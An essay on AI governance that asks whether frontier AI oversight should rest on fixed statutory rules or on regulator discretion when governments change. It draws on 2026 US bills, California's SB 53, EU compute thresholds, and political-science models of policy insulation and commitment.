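# Fixed Statutory Rules or Regulator Discretion: Overseeing Frontier AI When Governments Change

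## Rules, discretion and changes of government

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, trace the word "frontier" to a white paper they wrote with a larger group in July 2023. That paper used it for highly capable models that might severely threaten public safety, for example by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or by evading human control. A legislature that wants to oversee such models must decide how much to write into the law itself. It can enact a statutory rule, which is a duty, threshold or ban that stays the same until the legislature passes another law. Or it can delegate, giving a minister or agency discretion to decide what developers must do, which developers must do it, or when.

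The choice between fixed rules and discretion matters more when elections can replace the people who would exercise that discretion. In the United States, the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Government is divided between the parties because President Donald Trump, a Republican, stays in office until January 2029. The Associated Press (2026), in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, reported that he has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Anyone drafting a federal AI law now is writing for a president who is unenthusiastic about binding rules and for a successor whose views are unknown.

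### One duty written four ways

Lawmakers and officials could write at least four versions of a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release (the wording is invented).

1. A detailed statutory requirement: "Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must run the tests in Schedule 1 at least 30 days before release." Only the legislature can change this, and only by passing another act.
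2. A statutory duty whose content an agency sets by rule: "Anyone who trains a frontier model must test it before release, as the Commerce Department's rules require." The legislature can change the duty by a new act. The department can change the tests by issuing a new rule.
3. An open power to order tests: "The Secretary of Commerce may order a developer to test a model before release." Taking the power away requires an act, but a new secretary can change the policy by signing different orders, or none.
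4. An executive order or voluntary agreement: "Developers may give the government early access to their models for testing." A later president can end the order by signing another one, and a company that has only made a promise can withdraw it.

Actual proposals tend to mix fixed statutory rules with regulator discretion. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would set much of its content in statute. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to open covered models to the National Security Agency before release. The bill names the dangers that reviewers must look for (serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons) and gives them 30 days, with a possible 30 more. But it also tells the Commerce Department to write regulations,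 so an agency would decide some of the rules.

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill since revised, is closer to the second form. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), it would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that developers must adopt. The draft SAFE AI Act, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), is something like the third. It would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seems "unacceptably dangerous", a phrase that would constrain the next secretary very little. It would also let CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

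The fourth form is now in use at the federal level. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 told the Treasury and two security agencies to design a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A draft from the previous month had proposed 90 days. PPC Land (2026) reported that the president delayed signing it after industry objections, and that the signed order had the shorter period. Legislators did not vote on either period. The companies' own promises are even less strict. The accord that several of them signed with Trump in September 2026 now includes deadlines, such as having an external auditor by December 31, but a White House statement carried by CNA (2026) in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* said the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their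 compliance a month later.

An executive order can impose binding requirements. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on very large training runs, and Anderljung and Korinek note that it drew on the Defense Production Act to do so. Congress had delegated that power decades earlier for other purposes. The requirement was binding on companies while it lasted, but a president could revoke it by signing another order.

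### A scale with several dimensions

Rules and discretion are the ends of a scale, and most laws fall at more than one point on it. A law can fix one element rigidly and leave another largely to discretion, so it helps to look separately at whom the law covers, what it requires, when the duty applies and who enforces it.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, fixes its coverage and much of its timing in statute but gives large developers discretion over how they manage catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours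 if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, including the capability thresholds, and must then comply with them. A company can change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, but a new governor cannot change it.

Revisions to SB 53 reduced the discretion it gave state officials. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version let the state's attorney general update the definition of a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models within which the law defines frontier models). In the enacted version, the attorney general enforces the law but cannot update the definition. A state department reviews the definitions of frontier models and developers each year and may only recommend changes to the legislature.

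The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal Senate bill, also combines a fixed rule with discretion, here held by the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update, the bill would cover any model above 10^26 operations and let the department design the tests. The June 2026 order instead fixes the 30-day limit in its text and lets officials decide, through a classified process, which models count as "covered frontier models". Outsiders cannot check the criteria for coverage or whether the next administration has changed them.

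The effect of a missed government deadline can determine whether models are tested before release. The Gottheimer bill generally makes release depend on carrying out the National Security Agency's recommendations, but it also lets the developer release the model if the government misses its deadline. A later administration that dislikes the law could cut the reviewers' staff, so that reviews run late and models are released untested, without changing the statute. Under a licence requirement with no such clause, the same cuts would hold models back. Unlike the Gottheimer bill, some older statutes in other fields contain an automatic fallback, often called a hammer, which puts a strict rule into force when an agency misses a deadline.

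Proposals vary just as widely on enforcement. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic shared with Congress. The bill would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. Every other federal agency would lose any power to suspend one. This fixed limit on discretion would constrain a stricter successor administration more than a laxer one.

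### What the thresholds count

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's machines perform to produce a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations. The EU definition, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, essentially covers any mathematical operation or assignment, such as a single multiplication, on floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent fractions and very large quantities. The total does not depend on how fast the machines run. Ten thousand processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in a little under four months.

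AI law uses both totals. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Biden's order used 10^26, as SB 53 does now. When Anderljung and Korinek wrote in January 2024, the strongest existing models had used roughly the lower amount, and none had reached the higher. They also cited an estimate that computation for notable systems was growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold, the difference between the two thresholds, in about nineteen months.

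Rules count training operations because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and because for some years more computation reliably produced more capability. Anderljung and Korinek acknowledge that computation is a proxy for capability, and that capability is only a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make this criticism much more forcefully. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did better the longer it ran on a question, and that extra computation adds nothing to the training total. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

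Counting training computation is also harder than it sounds. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation that produced synthetic training data, or the part of a failed run that engineers had to repeat. On a related question, SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. Other jurisdictions may count differently.

This kind of decay is called rule obsolescence, the growing gap between a fixed rule and what safety requires as the technology changes. A threshold can miss dangerous small models while covering ordinary large ones. The obvious remedy is to let an agency change the threshold, as EU law does. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member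 states objects. The Commission can also designate a model individually. Developers, in turn, may try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, 2025). Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating is enough. If capability increasingly comes from something other than training computation, a regulator who revises the threshold every month is still revising the wrong quantity. Their objection seems right, but it applies only to this particular measure. They favour a different trigger, such as a company's research spending, over giving up on triggers.

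### Who has to agree, and who gets replaced

In the United States, agencies usually make rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from the public, and issues a final rule with reasons, which opponents can challenge in court. If new leadership wants to repeal the rule, the agency generally has to follow the same steps, and the law sets some limits on how abruptly it can reverse its position. A rule therefore takes longer to undo than an order but less time than a statute.

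Changing the law by statute is slow because it requires the consent of several bodies or offices, known as veto points. A federal bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers if the president refuses. Ending Senate debate on most bills also takes 60 votes. The new Democratic majorities fall short of these thresholds, so they cannot enact an AI statute over Trump's objection without many Republican votes. Had such a statute already existed, the same veto points would have prevented a president who disliked it from repealing it alone.

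Electoral turnover, in which an election replaces those who control a legislature or executive, therefore means different things in different constitutions. In a presidential system, elections are held on fixed dates and often replace only part of the government. A midterm election can change control of Congress and leave every agency head in place, while a presidential election can replace agency heads and leave control of Congress unchanged. In a parliamentary system the government depends on a majority in the legislature, so a single election can replace both the ministers who hold discretionary powers and the majority that writes statutes. A British government with a solid Commons majority can repeal its predecessor's act in a session, so a statute protects a policy less there than in the United States. Coalition governments find it harder to change the law because each partner can refuse.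 The EU requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and Council, yet it amended its AI Act in July 2026, two years after the original took effect. Any statute can be changed, though this is harder than changing an order, sometimes much harder.

A policy can change in practice without changing on paper. Political hazard is the risk that a later holder of power will reverse a policy, deprive it of money and staff, or misuse it. Political scientists distinguish bureaucratic drift from coalitional drift. Bureaucratic drift is an agency's movement away from what the enacting legislature wanted. Coalitional drift happens when a different coalition takes control of the legislature and its agencies and wants something else, even though the legislature and agencies may work well together. Insulation is any design that makes a policy harder for successors to change. It usually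 reduces performance, but officials who expect to lose office have reasons to accept that.

### What counts as safer

Safety means a lower expected loss from severe harm, which is the sum of each severe outcome's probability multiplied by the damage it would do. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk gives a usable threshold for "severe", which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some class of accident has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year and would kill a thousand people. The expected loss is ten lives a year. A testing duty that halves the chance saves five lives a year in expectation, but a duty that covers the wrong models saves none for as long as it remains in force.

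More regulation does not necessarily make the public safer, and neither does more durable regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how a computation threshold could lead companies to keep models just under the line and regulators to use scarce staff to audit them, with no matching gain in safety. Delaying a model's release can also be risky, since a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers exploit them. And a law that is hard to change keeps its bad provisions as well as its good ones. The Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. This preemption would be as hard for a later Congress to undo as the protections, so the public would be left less safe if the federal duty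 turned out to be weaker than the state laws it replaced.

These effects are difficult to measure because there is no record of severe AI accidents to compare across legal regimes. Baker Botts observed in November 2026 that, judging by the incidents the leading laboratories had disclosed, AI had not yet caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Estimates therefore have to rely on theory, smaller incidents, and fields such as drugs or nuclear power that have been regulated for longer.

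Why lawmakers choose rules or discretion is a separate question from how that choice affects expected loss. They may write detailed statutes because they distrust the next government, because they distrust the agency, or because they needed to include the detail to reach a deal. A finding that legislators write more detailed laws when they fear losing power would help explain the choice, but it would be almost no help in estimating the effect on expected loss. A rule that binds future governments can save lives or fail to cover the next dangerous model, whether the legislators who wrote it were selfish or sincere.

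## Why officials who expect to lose office bind their successors

People who create a government programme control it only while they hold office. Their successors inherit the legal power to change it and often have a political reason to do so. Alexander Hamilton observed in the *Federalist Papers* in the 1780s that successors often treat undoing a predecessor's work as "the best proof" of their own "capacity and desert" (quoted in de Figueiredo, 2001, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*).

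Since the 1980s, political scientists have developed a theory that officials who expect to lose office give up some of a programme's performance to make it harder for opponents to undo. The theory grew out of a separate concern, about civil servants.

### Controlling an agency through its procedures

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, asked whether and how elected politicians can get unelected officials to carry out their intentions. Officials know more than legislators do about their subject and their own conduct, so they can move policy towards their own preferences, which is called bureaucratic drift. Legislators can watch the agency and punish it afterwards, but that takes time, and companies and citizens may have adapted to its decision by then. Legislators can instead fix the agency's procedures in advance. In a line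 that de Figueiredo quotes, McCubbins and his co-authors wrote that procedural requirements "limit an agency's range of feasible policy actions".

Notice and comment, for example, stops an agency from surprising anybody with a rule, because the agency must publish the proposal first. Groups that would lose from the rule complain to legislators, who can press the agency before it commits itself. Legislators can also choose who takes part, perhaps by making the agency consult a particular group or by making that group's opponents prove their case. Political scientists call this stacking the deck, because it favours the people whom legislators meant to help without requiring legislators to make each decision. But it may not work. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* studied a reform of doctors' Medicare fees and found that the agency responded more to doctors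 who expected fee cuts than to the reform's intended beneficiaries.

Procedures can also protect existing policy from change in either direction. *Political origins of APA* (2015) argues that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies make rules, began a body of law that restricts discretion and so tends to favour the status quo.

De Figueiredo objects that in most models of this kind, the legislators never change. Horn and Shepsle addressed this gap in a 1989 commentary on a follow-up paper by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. They argued that legislators who guard against bureaucratic drift can expose a policy to coalitional drift. Suppose Congress creates a testing office for AI models and makes it request its budget every year. While the law's sponsors control the budget committee, they can punish the office for going easy on developers. But opponents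 who later take over the committee can use the same power to punish the office for testing at all. A guaranteed budget would protect the office from those opponents but weaken the sponsors' control over it.

Jonathan Macey (1992), in *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies*, argued that legislators can limit both kinds of drift, without having to choose between them, if they design the agency carefully at the start. He also thought that McCubbins and his co-authors had overrated slow procedures, since delay gives later interest groups and a later Congress time to work their own preferences into the policy.

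A detailed statutory rule can ease the trade-off. If the statute names the tests and the models it covers, the agency has little room to drift, and a new coalition has to pass an act to change anything. But the sponsors have to accept that the rule will become outdated, and the agency may still not enforce it.

Murray Horn (1995), in *The Political Economy of Public Administration*, argued that legislators care what happens to a policy after they leave office because their supporters care. A group offers votes, money or cooperation today in return for benefits that will arrive over many years, and it will offer less if the next majority can cancel them. Horn treated this as a problem of commitment. Legislators who can make the benefits last get more support now, so they have a reason to bind their successors even if they are neither far-sighted nor public-spirited.

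### Moe on winners who burden their own agencies

Terry Moe put interest groups at the centre of the theory, first in a chapter of Chubb and Peterson's *Can the Government Govern?* (1989) and then in a 1990 essay, *The Politics of Structural Choice*. He wrote that a group that wins power can give a new agency any structure it likes, but "it does not own what it creates". Its opponents may run the agency after the next election, with every legal right to wreck it. The winners foresee this, so they build protections into the agency from the start.

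Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on Moe's 1989 chapter, lists the defences he had in mind. The winning group can write detailed legislation that restricts the agency's mandate and procedures. It can staff the agency with professionals, who tend to resist political interference, and limit the number of political appointees. It can also oppose formal oversight, place the agency somewhere safe within the government, or shift decisions towards the courts. These defences also restrict the agency's friends, because a sympathetic agency head who wants to respond to a new danger has the same narrow mandate as a hostile one who wants to ignore it. Moe concluded that winners choose designs they would never choose "on technical grounds alone".

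These defences would not help if opponents could simply repeal them. Moe argued that the many veto points in American government make a law hard to pass and therefore hard to reverse. He and Michael Caldwell wrote in 1994 that "whatever is formalized will tend to endure". They thought the same tactic would fail under a parliamentary government.

The losing side also shapes the agency, because the winners usually need some of its votes. According to Wikisum, Moe thought that opponents use this influence to cripple the agency. They ask for procedures that let them present evidence, appeal and delay. They also want politicians to be able to intervene in the agency, and want it to have to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences. Presidents then add structures of their own, since they want central control. Both supporters and opponents shaped the Occupational Safety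 and Health Administration, which regulates safety at work. Labour unions, fearing for the future, imposed provisions to force it to act, while business used the compromise to split up its functions.

It is therefore hard to infer motive from the detail in a statute. Sponsors who fear the next government may add a deadline, a list of factors to weigh or a right of appeal, but so may opponents who want the law to fail. The Gottheimer bill sets a deadline for government reviewers. A lax administration could exploit the deadline by working slowly, but it also prevents a strict administration from stalling a release indefinitely. The bill's wording does not show which effect mattered to the people who wrote it.

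According to Wikisum's summary of his essay, Moe later criticised McCubbins, Noll and Weingast for describing agency design as an agreement that suits lobbyists, legislators and bureaucrats, and leaving out the losing side, on whom the majority forces it. If he is right, successors from that side who dismantle an agency are not breaking a bargain, because they never agreed to one.

### When rivals leave each other's programmes alone

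De Figueiredo thought Moe had treated political uncertainty as a constant when it varies a great deal. He notes that Japan's Liberal Democrats governed without interruption from 1955 to 1992, while control in the United States was much less certain over the same period. He turned Moe's argument into two game-theoretic models to find out how differences in uncertainty matter.

In the reciprocity game, two groups, A and B, compete for office over an endless series of periods, and neither can insulate its programme from being overturned by the other. In each period A wins with probability γ (gamma) and B wins otherwise. The winner puts its own programme into effect and decides whether to overturn its rival's. A programme that stands alone is worth 1 per period to its owner and nothing to the other side. If both programmes stand, each group gets β (beta), a number between 0 and 1. The discount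 factor, δ (delta), measures how much the groups care about the future. With δ = 0.9, a benefit in the next period counts for 90 percent of the same benefit today.

In a hypothetical case, group A wants mandatory testing of AI models and group B wants faster permits for data centres. β is high if each group can accept the other's programme, and low if the testing rules make the permits nearly useless.

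Suppose that A takes office while B's programme is in place. By overturning it, A gets 1 now. B then retaliates by overturning A's programme whenever it holds office, and de Figueiredo assumes that it never stops. From the next period on, A gets 1 when it is in office and nothing when it is not. A's total, after discounting, is

1 + δγ / (1 − δ).

If A leaves B's programme alone, and B does the same in return, A gets β in every period, for a total of β / (1 − δ). Restraint is better for A when

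β > 1 − δ + δγ.

For B, replace γ with 1 − γ. Both groups have to prefer restraint, and the stronger group is harder to satisfy, so mutual restraint requires

β > 1 − δ·min(γ, 1 − γ).

With δ = 0.9 and even odds, β has to exceed 0.55. If A wins 80 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 0.82. The weaker group's threshold is then only 0.28, but the stronger group has little retaliation to fear and overturns the weaker group's programme anyway.

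In this game, rivals find restraint easiest at even odds, since each can expect to suffer under the other before long. Moe's argument would suggest the opposite, that rivals are most destructive when neither knows who will win next. According to a footnote in the paper, if the two groups took turns in office on a fixed schedule, the threshold would be 1 / (1 + δ), or about 0.53. That is slightly lower than the 0.55 for a coin toss, because an offender would know that punishment was coming in the next period. The prospect of losing office therefore supports restraint, and uncertainty about the date weakens it a little.

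The result holds only if β is above one half, whatever the odds, which means that the two groups together must get more from coexistence than one group gets from having its way. De Figueiredo gives several reasons why they might. Groups may dislike risk, a policy may work better when it stays the same, or each side may care most about a different issue. He also shows that restraint is possible on a single issue if both sides dislike extreme outcomes enough to accept a policy in the middle. Two parties that disagree about how strictly to test AI models could therefore settle on moderate tests, though probably not if one of them thinks any mandatory test is ruinous.

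He also considers divided government, assuming that a group must control several institutions at once to change policy and that existing policy stays in place when control is split. With three institutions and an independent 80 percent chance of winning each, the stronger group has full control 51 percent of the time and its rival less than 1 percent. By his formula, the threshold for restraint rises from 0.55 to about 0.65 at even odds, and from 0.82 to about 0.99 at 80:20 (these figures are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper). Veto points keep the stronger group's policy in place even when it loses an election or two, so it has even less reason to tolerate its rival's policy. He admits that the assumption of independence is unrealistic, since a party that wins the presidency tends to do well in Congress too.

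### When a group pays to insulate its programme

In the insulation game, a group can also choose to make its programme permanent when it first takes office. The rival can still introduce a programme of its own, but it cannot remove the permanent one. The group then keeps only a share α (alpha) of its programme's value, both in and out of office. An α of 0.7 means that the permanent, rigid version is worth 70 percent of the flexible version.

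The choice is easiest to work through if the rival does not insulate and each side overturns whatever it can. A group that does not insulate gets 1 now and 1 in every later period in office. Its total is [(1 − δ) + δγ] / (1 − δ), where γ is now that group's own chance of winning. A group that insulates gets α now and α in every later period in office. When the rival is in office both programmes stand, so the group gets αβ instead of nothing. Its total is α[(1 − δ) + δ(γ + (1 − γ)β)] / (1 − δ). Insulation is worth the cost when the insulated total is larger, which means

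α > [(1 − δ) + δγ] / [(1 − δ) + δ(γ + (1 − γ)β)].

The same condition appears in de Figueiredo's appendix. The numbers below are derived from his payoffs, with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.6. At even odds, for example, the flexible programme is worth 5.5 in total and the insulated one 8.2 times α, so the insulated programme is worth more only if α exceeds 5.5 / 8.2, or about 0.67.

| Group's chance of winning each period | α needed if the rival does not insulate | Largest loss of value worth accepting | α needed if the rival does insulate |
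|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 61% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 12% | 0.85 |

A group that expects to win one election in five would give up three-fifths of its programme's value to keep the rest, while one that expects to win four in five would give up about an eighth. The last column uses another of de Figueiredo's formulas, for a rival that insulates its programme at the first chance. The thresholds in that column are all lower because, once the rival's programme is permanent, a group's own flexible programme will never again be the only one in place, so it is worth less even when the group holds office.

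Suppose insulation removes a quarter of a programme's value, so α is 0.75. In an 80:20 contest, only the weaker group insulates, while at even odds both do. If insulation removes half the value, the weaker group in an 80:20 contest still insulates, but at even odds neither group does. This illustrates de Figueiredo's general result that close competition makes it more likely that both groups insulate or that neither does, while lopsided competition makes it more likely that only the weaker group does. When α is between 0.58 and 0.67 and the odds are even, each group's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both could then end up with rigid programmes that neither would have chosen if it had trusted the other to stay flexible.

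The assumption that each side overturns what it can affects the result when the odds are even, because a β of 0.6 is then above the 0.55 that mutual restraint requires. A group that takes office with its rival's programme in place could leave it alone and collect a total of 6 instead of 5.5, so it would insulate only if α exceeded about 0.73. Insulation is therefore less useful to rivals who have learned to tolerate each other.

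De Figueiredo also keeps α constant, which suits a subsidy or a licensing board better than a rule about fast-moving technology. Suppose instead that the insulated programme loses 10 percent of its remaining value every period and nobody can update it. With the other numbers unchanged, the weaker group in the 80:20 contest needs a starting α of 0.72 instead of 0.39. At even odds, the required α exceeds 1, so neither group would insulate, even if the rigid version were perfect at first. The risk that rules will become obsolete should therefore discourage groups from fixing them in statute, unless they expect to be out of office most of the time. This extension is not in the paper, and its results depend on the 10 percent rate. More groups would choose to insulate a rule that lost value more slowly.

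### What this corrects in Moe, and how much depends on veto points

De Figueiredo agrees with Moe that agencies get insulated and that this makes them work less well, but he disagrees about who insulates them. Moe's main examples were environmentalists, who insulated the Environmental Protection Agency, and consumer groups, who insulated the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Both groups were used to being shut out of power and had good reason to expect a short turn in it. De Figueiredo points out that Moe did not ask what business groups, the usual winners, would have done in their place. According to the figures in the table, business groups would have kept the agency flexible and relied on winning again.

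Only weak groups' programmes perform badly because of insulation. Voters may then conclude that these groups are bad at governing.

De Figueiredo and Moe disagree partly over the meaning of "political uncertainty." De Figueiredo defines it as greatest when the odds of winning are even. If Moe means the risk of losing, which keeps growing as a group's chances fall, then the insulation game supports him, as De Figueiredo acknowledges in a footnote. De Figueiredo's substantive correction is that officials respond to how often they expect to lose, so a close race gives them only a moderate reason to bind their successors.

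In the journal version of the paper, de Figueiredo (2002) organised the results by the number of veto points in a political system. Where there are few, a new majority can repeal a programme and its protection together, so the reciprocity game applies and close competition favours restraint. Where there are many, a statute can insulate a programme from later majorities, and electorally weak groups use statutes for this purpose. He concluded that the conditions for insulation are rare and that electoral competition is not a main cause of inefficient bureaucracy.

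The conclusion that most agencies are not insulated seems too strong for regulation. In the working paper, de Figueiredo draws it from the claim that only weak groups insulate agencies, by assuming that agencies are created evenly over time and so mostly by the usual winners. But President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency by a reorganisation plan in 1970, and Congress passed the acts behind the workplace safety agency in 1970 and the consumer safety agency in 1972. If outsiders tend to create safety regulators in short bursts, insulated agencies could be rare in government as a whole but common among safety regulators.

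The veto points that protect a statute after it passes also make it harder to pass. The insulation game leaves this out, because De Figueiredo assumes that whoever is in office can put a programme into effect, with or without insulation. The groups with the strongest reason to insulate are weak, so they have trouble finding 60 senators. To win the missing votes, they may have to accept the crippling provisions that Moe described, and α would then be lower than they had planned. One would therefore expect this kind of insulation mainly after an accident or a landslide, when a weak group briefly has more votes than usual.

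### Insulation without fixed rules

An official can protect a policy without writing fixed rules. Most of the defences on Moe's list would leave somebody with discretion and are meant to ensure that the right person has it. The best example in de Figueiredo's paper is the American tariff, where Congress protected a policy by delegating.

By de Figueiredo's count, Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in five. Tariffs generally rose under Republicans and fell under Democrats, although a Republican Congress also cut them in 1909. When the Democrats returned to power in the 1930s, they wanted cuts that would last. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 gave the president control over tariffs instead of setting a permanent low rate. Following Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast, de Figueiredo argues that presidents answer to the whole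 country and tend to favour freer trade than members of Congress do, so even a Republican president would restrain a Republican Congress.

The Democrats had insulated their policy by giving an official more discretion, because they could predict which way he would lean. De Figueiredo presents them as the electorally weak party that his theory says will insulate. Their record before 1932 fits that description, but they went on to control Congress for most of the next sixty years. In the insulation game, a party that foresaw this would have little reason to insulate its policy. A group's choice in the game depends on what it believes about its own future, which is hard to infer from past elections.

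De Figueiredo uses early radio regulation as an example of a group that saw no need to insulate policy from its opponents. The United States had no broadcast stations at the start of 1919 and 564 in 1922. Their signals interfered with one another, and court rulings in 1923 and 1926 left the Secretary of Commerce almost powerless to manage the airwaves. Broadcasters, listeners and religious groups all wanted regulation. Congress created a radio commission in 1927 and left nearly everything to its discretion, subject mainly to a duty to serve the public interest. In 1934, Congress replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission, which it gave the same discretion, and limited the courts' power to review the new body's decisions. De Figueiredo argues that the broadcasters could accept this because they did not expect opponents to capture the agency.

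His own evidence suggests a simpler explanation. When the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's powers in 1943, it described radio as a field "both new and dynamic". Legislators who cannot predict what a regulator will need to decide have a technical reason to give it discretion, whoever they expect to win the next election. The radio case fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either.

An independent commission, a professional staff or a sympathetic court can adapt to new facts, unlike a fixed threshold, but it may no longer protect a policy once its members change. A president can appoint new commissioners as terms expire, and new judges over a longer period, while a number in a statute stays the same. A group should therefore prefer fixed rules to a friendly agency when it trusts neither the future appointees nor the staff, and when it can state today what it will want in ten years.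 AI legislators may well have that distrust, but stating what they will want in ten years is much harder, given how quickly training computation lost value as a measure of capability.

The choice of agency may also give a program some protection from later administrations. The Gottheimer bill would have the National Security Agency review models. If a new president would find that agency's career staff harder to redirect than the Commerce Department's, the reviews would be in what Moe called a safe location. But the bill's sponsors may equally have chosen the agency for its expertise in cyber threats.

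### Other reasons for detail or vagueness

Legislators may also write detailed or vague laws for reasons unrelated to their successors, such as avoiding blame. De Figueiredo cites Douglas Arnold's 1990 argument that legislators delegate so that they can blame the agency for unpopular decisions. A member of Congress who doesn't want to be responsible for blocking a popular AI model, or for releasing one that later causes harm, has a reason to let the Commerce Secretary decide. This motive leads to vague statutes, even from legislators who are sure they will lose the next election.

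Legislators who distrust the present agency write more detailed statutes. Wikisum's notes on a 1995 article by Kathleen Bawn describe a trade-off between uncertainty about what the agency will do and uncertainty about which regulation is best. Legislators who leave an agency free get more of its expertise but less assurance about how the agency will use it. Epstein and O'Halloran similarly argue that Congress delegates more where it handles a subject badly itself, and less where it fears that the executive will pursue its own goals. In both accounts, the threat comes from whoever runs the agency now.

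Lobbying can favour either broad discretion or narrow rules. The broadcasters of the 1920s favoured a powerful commission because they expected it to serve them and because its licensing rules would keep competitors out. A company that fears its regulator will prefer a narrow statute that lets it appeal to a judge. The court requirement in Anthropic's draft bill is a provision of this kind, and could reflect a wish for stable rules or a wish to be left alone. Legislators have their own reason to give up control of an agency. According to Wikisum, Moe argued that this power can be a curse for them because "both sides will descend on them repeatedly". They can escape some of this pressure by putting the agency beyond their own reach, which then looks like an attempt to insulate it from their successors.

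Some people believe that elected legislators should make the law. McCubbins, in a separate essay, traces this view to the Jeffersonians, who thought that Congress must write specific statutes because officials with wide latitude to interpret a law would in effect be making it. A legislator who holds this view will write detailed statutes whether their seat is safe or marginal.

These motives are hard to separate in the most important current case. If the new Democratic majorities in Congress write a detailed AI bill, they could be trying to restrain President Trump's Commerce Department, the next president's, or both. A detailed law from a party that also held the presidency would be better evidence that legislators were worried about their successors, because it would restrict an agency run by their own party.

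## When fixed rules protect better than discretion

A government can gain from binding itself even if it never expects to lose an election. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that officials who always choose the best policy for the present situation can do worse, by their own standards, than officials who must follow a rule. This happens because people plan around what they expect the government to do later.

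Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once people have, its best response is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and army engineers then protect them. A law against building there would prevent both the houses and the cost of protecting them. Announcing that the government will never build levees would not work, because nobody would believe it.

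Kydland and Prescott set out the argument for two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and welfare S depends on all four. The public settles x₁ before the government carries out π₂, but has already guessed what π₂ will be. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a government with discretion ignores its own influence on it. It leaves out

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)],

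which is the effect of the expected policy on the earlier decision, multiplied by how much that decision matters to welfare. Discretion is as good as a rule only if one of these is zero. The committee for the Nobel Prize (2004) gave tax rates and monetary policy as examples of such choices. In the monetary case, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. Policymakers with discretion are tempted to create a surprise, people see it coming, and the country ends up with more inflation and the same unemployment.

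Suppose an AI regulator announces that it will block any model whose developer skipped tests for biological-weapons risk during training. A company skips them, finishes the model and signs contracts with hospitals and banks. Blocking the model would hurt those customers, so even a careful regulator might accept a promise to run the tests next time. Companies that foresee this will skip the tests. Under a statute that bars untested models, the regulator would have no power to make that exception.

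Elections make this harder because, as Kydland and Prescott point out, a change of administration immediately alters expectations about future policy. A developer deciding in 2026 whether to hire testers for models it will release in 2029 has to guess what the next president's officials will want, while a fixed duty would let it plan.

This argument supports commitment, but not rigid numbers in particular. A rule in this sense can specify different responses to different events, as long as the government chooses the responses beforehand. But someone must be able to write a good rule in advance, which is the hard part with frontier AI.

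### Rules and standards

Lawyers make a related distinction between rules and standards. In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow defined a rule as a law whose content lawmakers set before people act, and a standard as one whose content a judge or official sets afterwards. For example, a threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule, whereas the duty of "reasonable care" in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was a standard.

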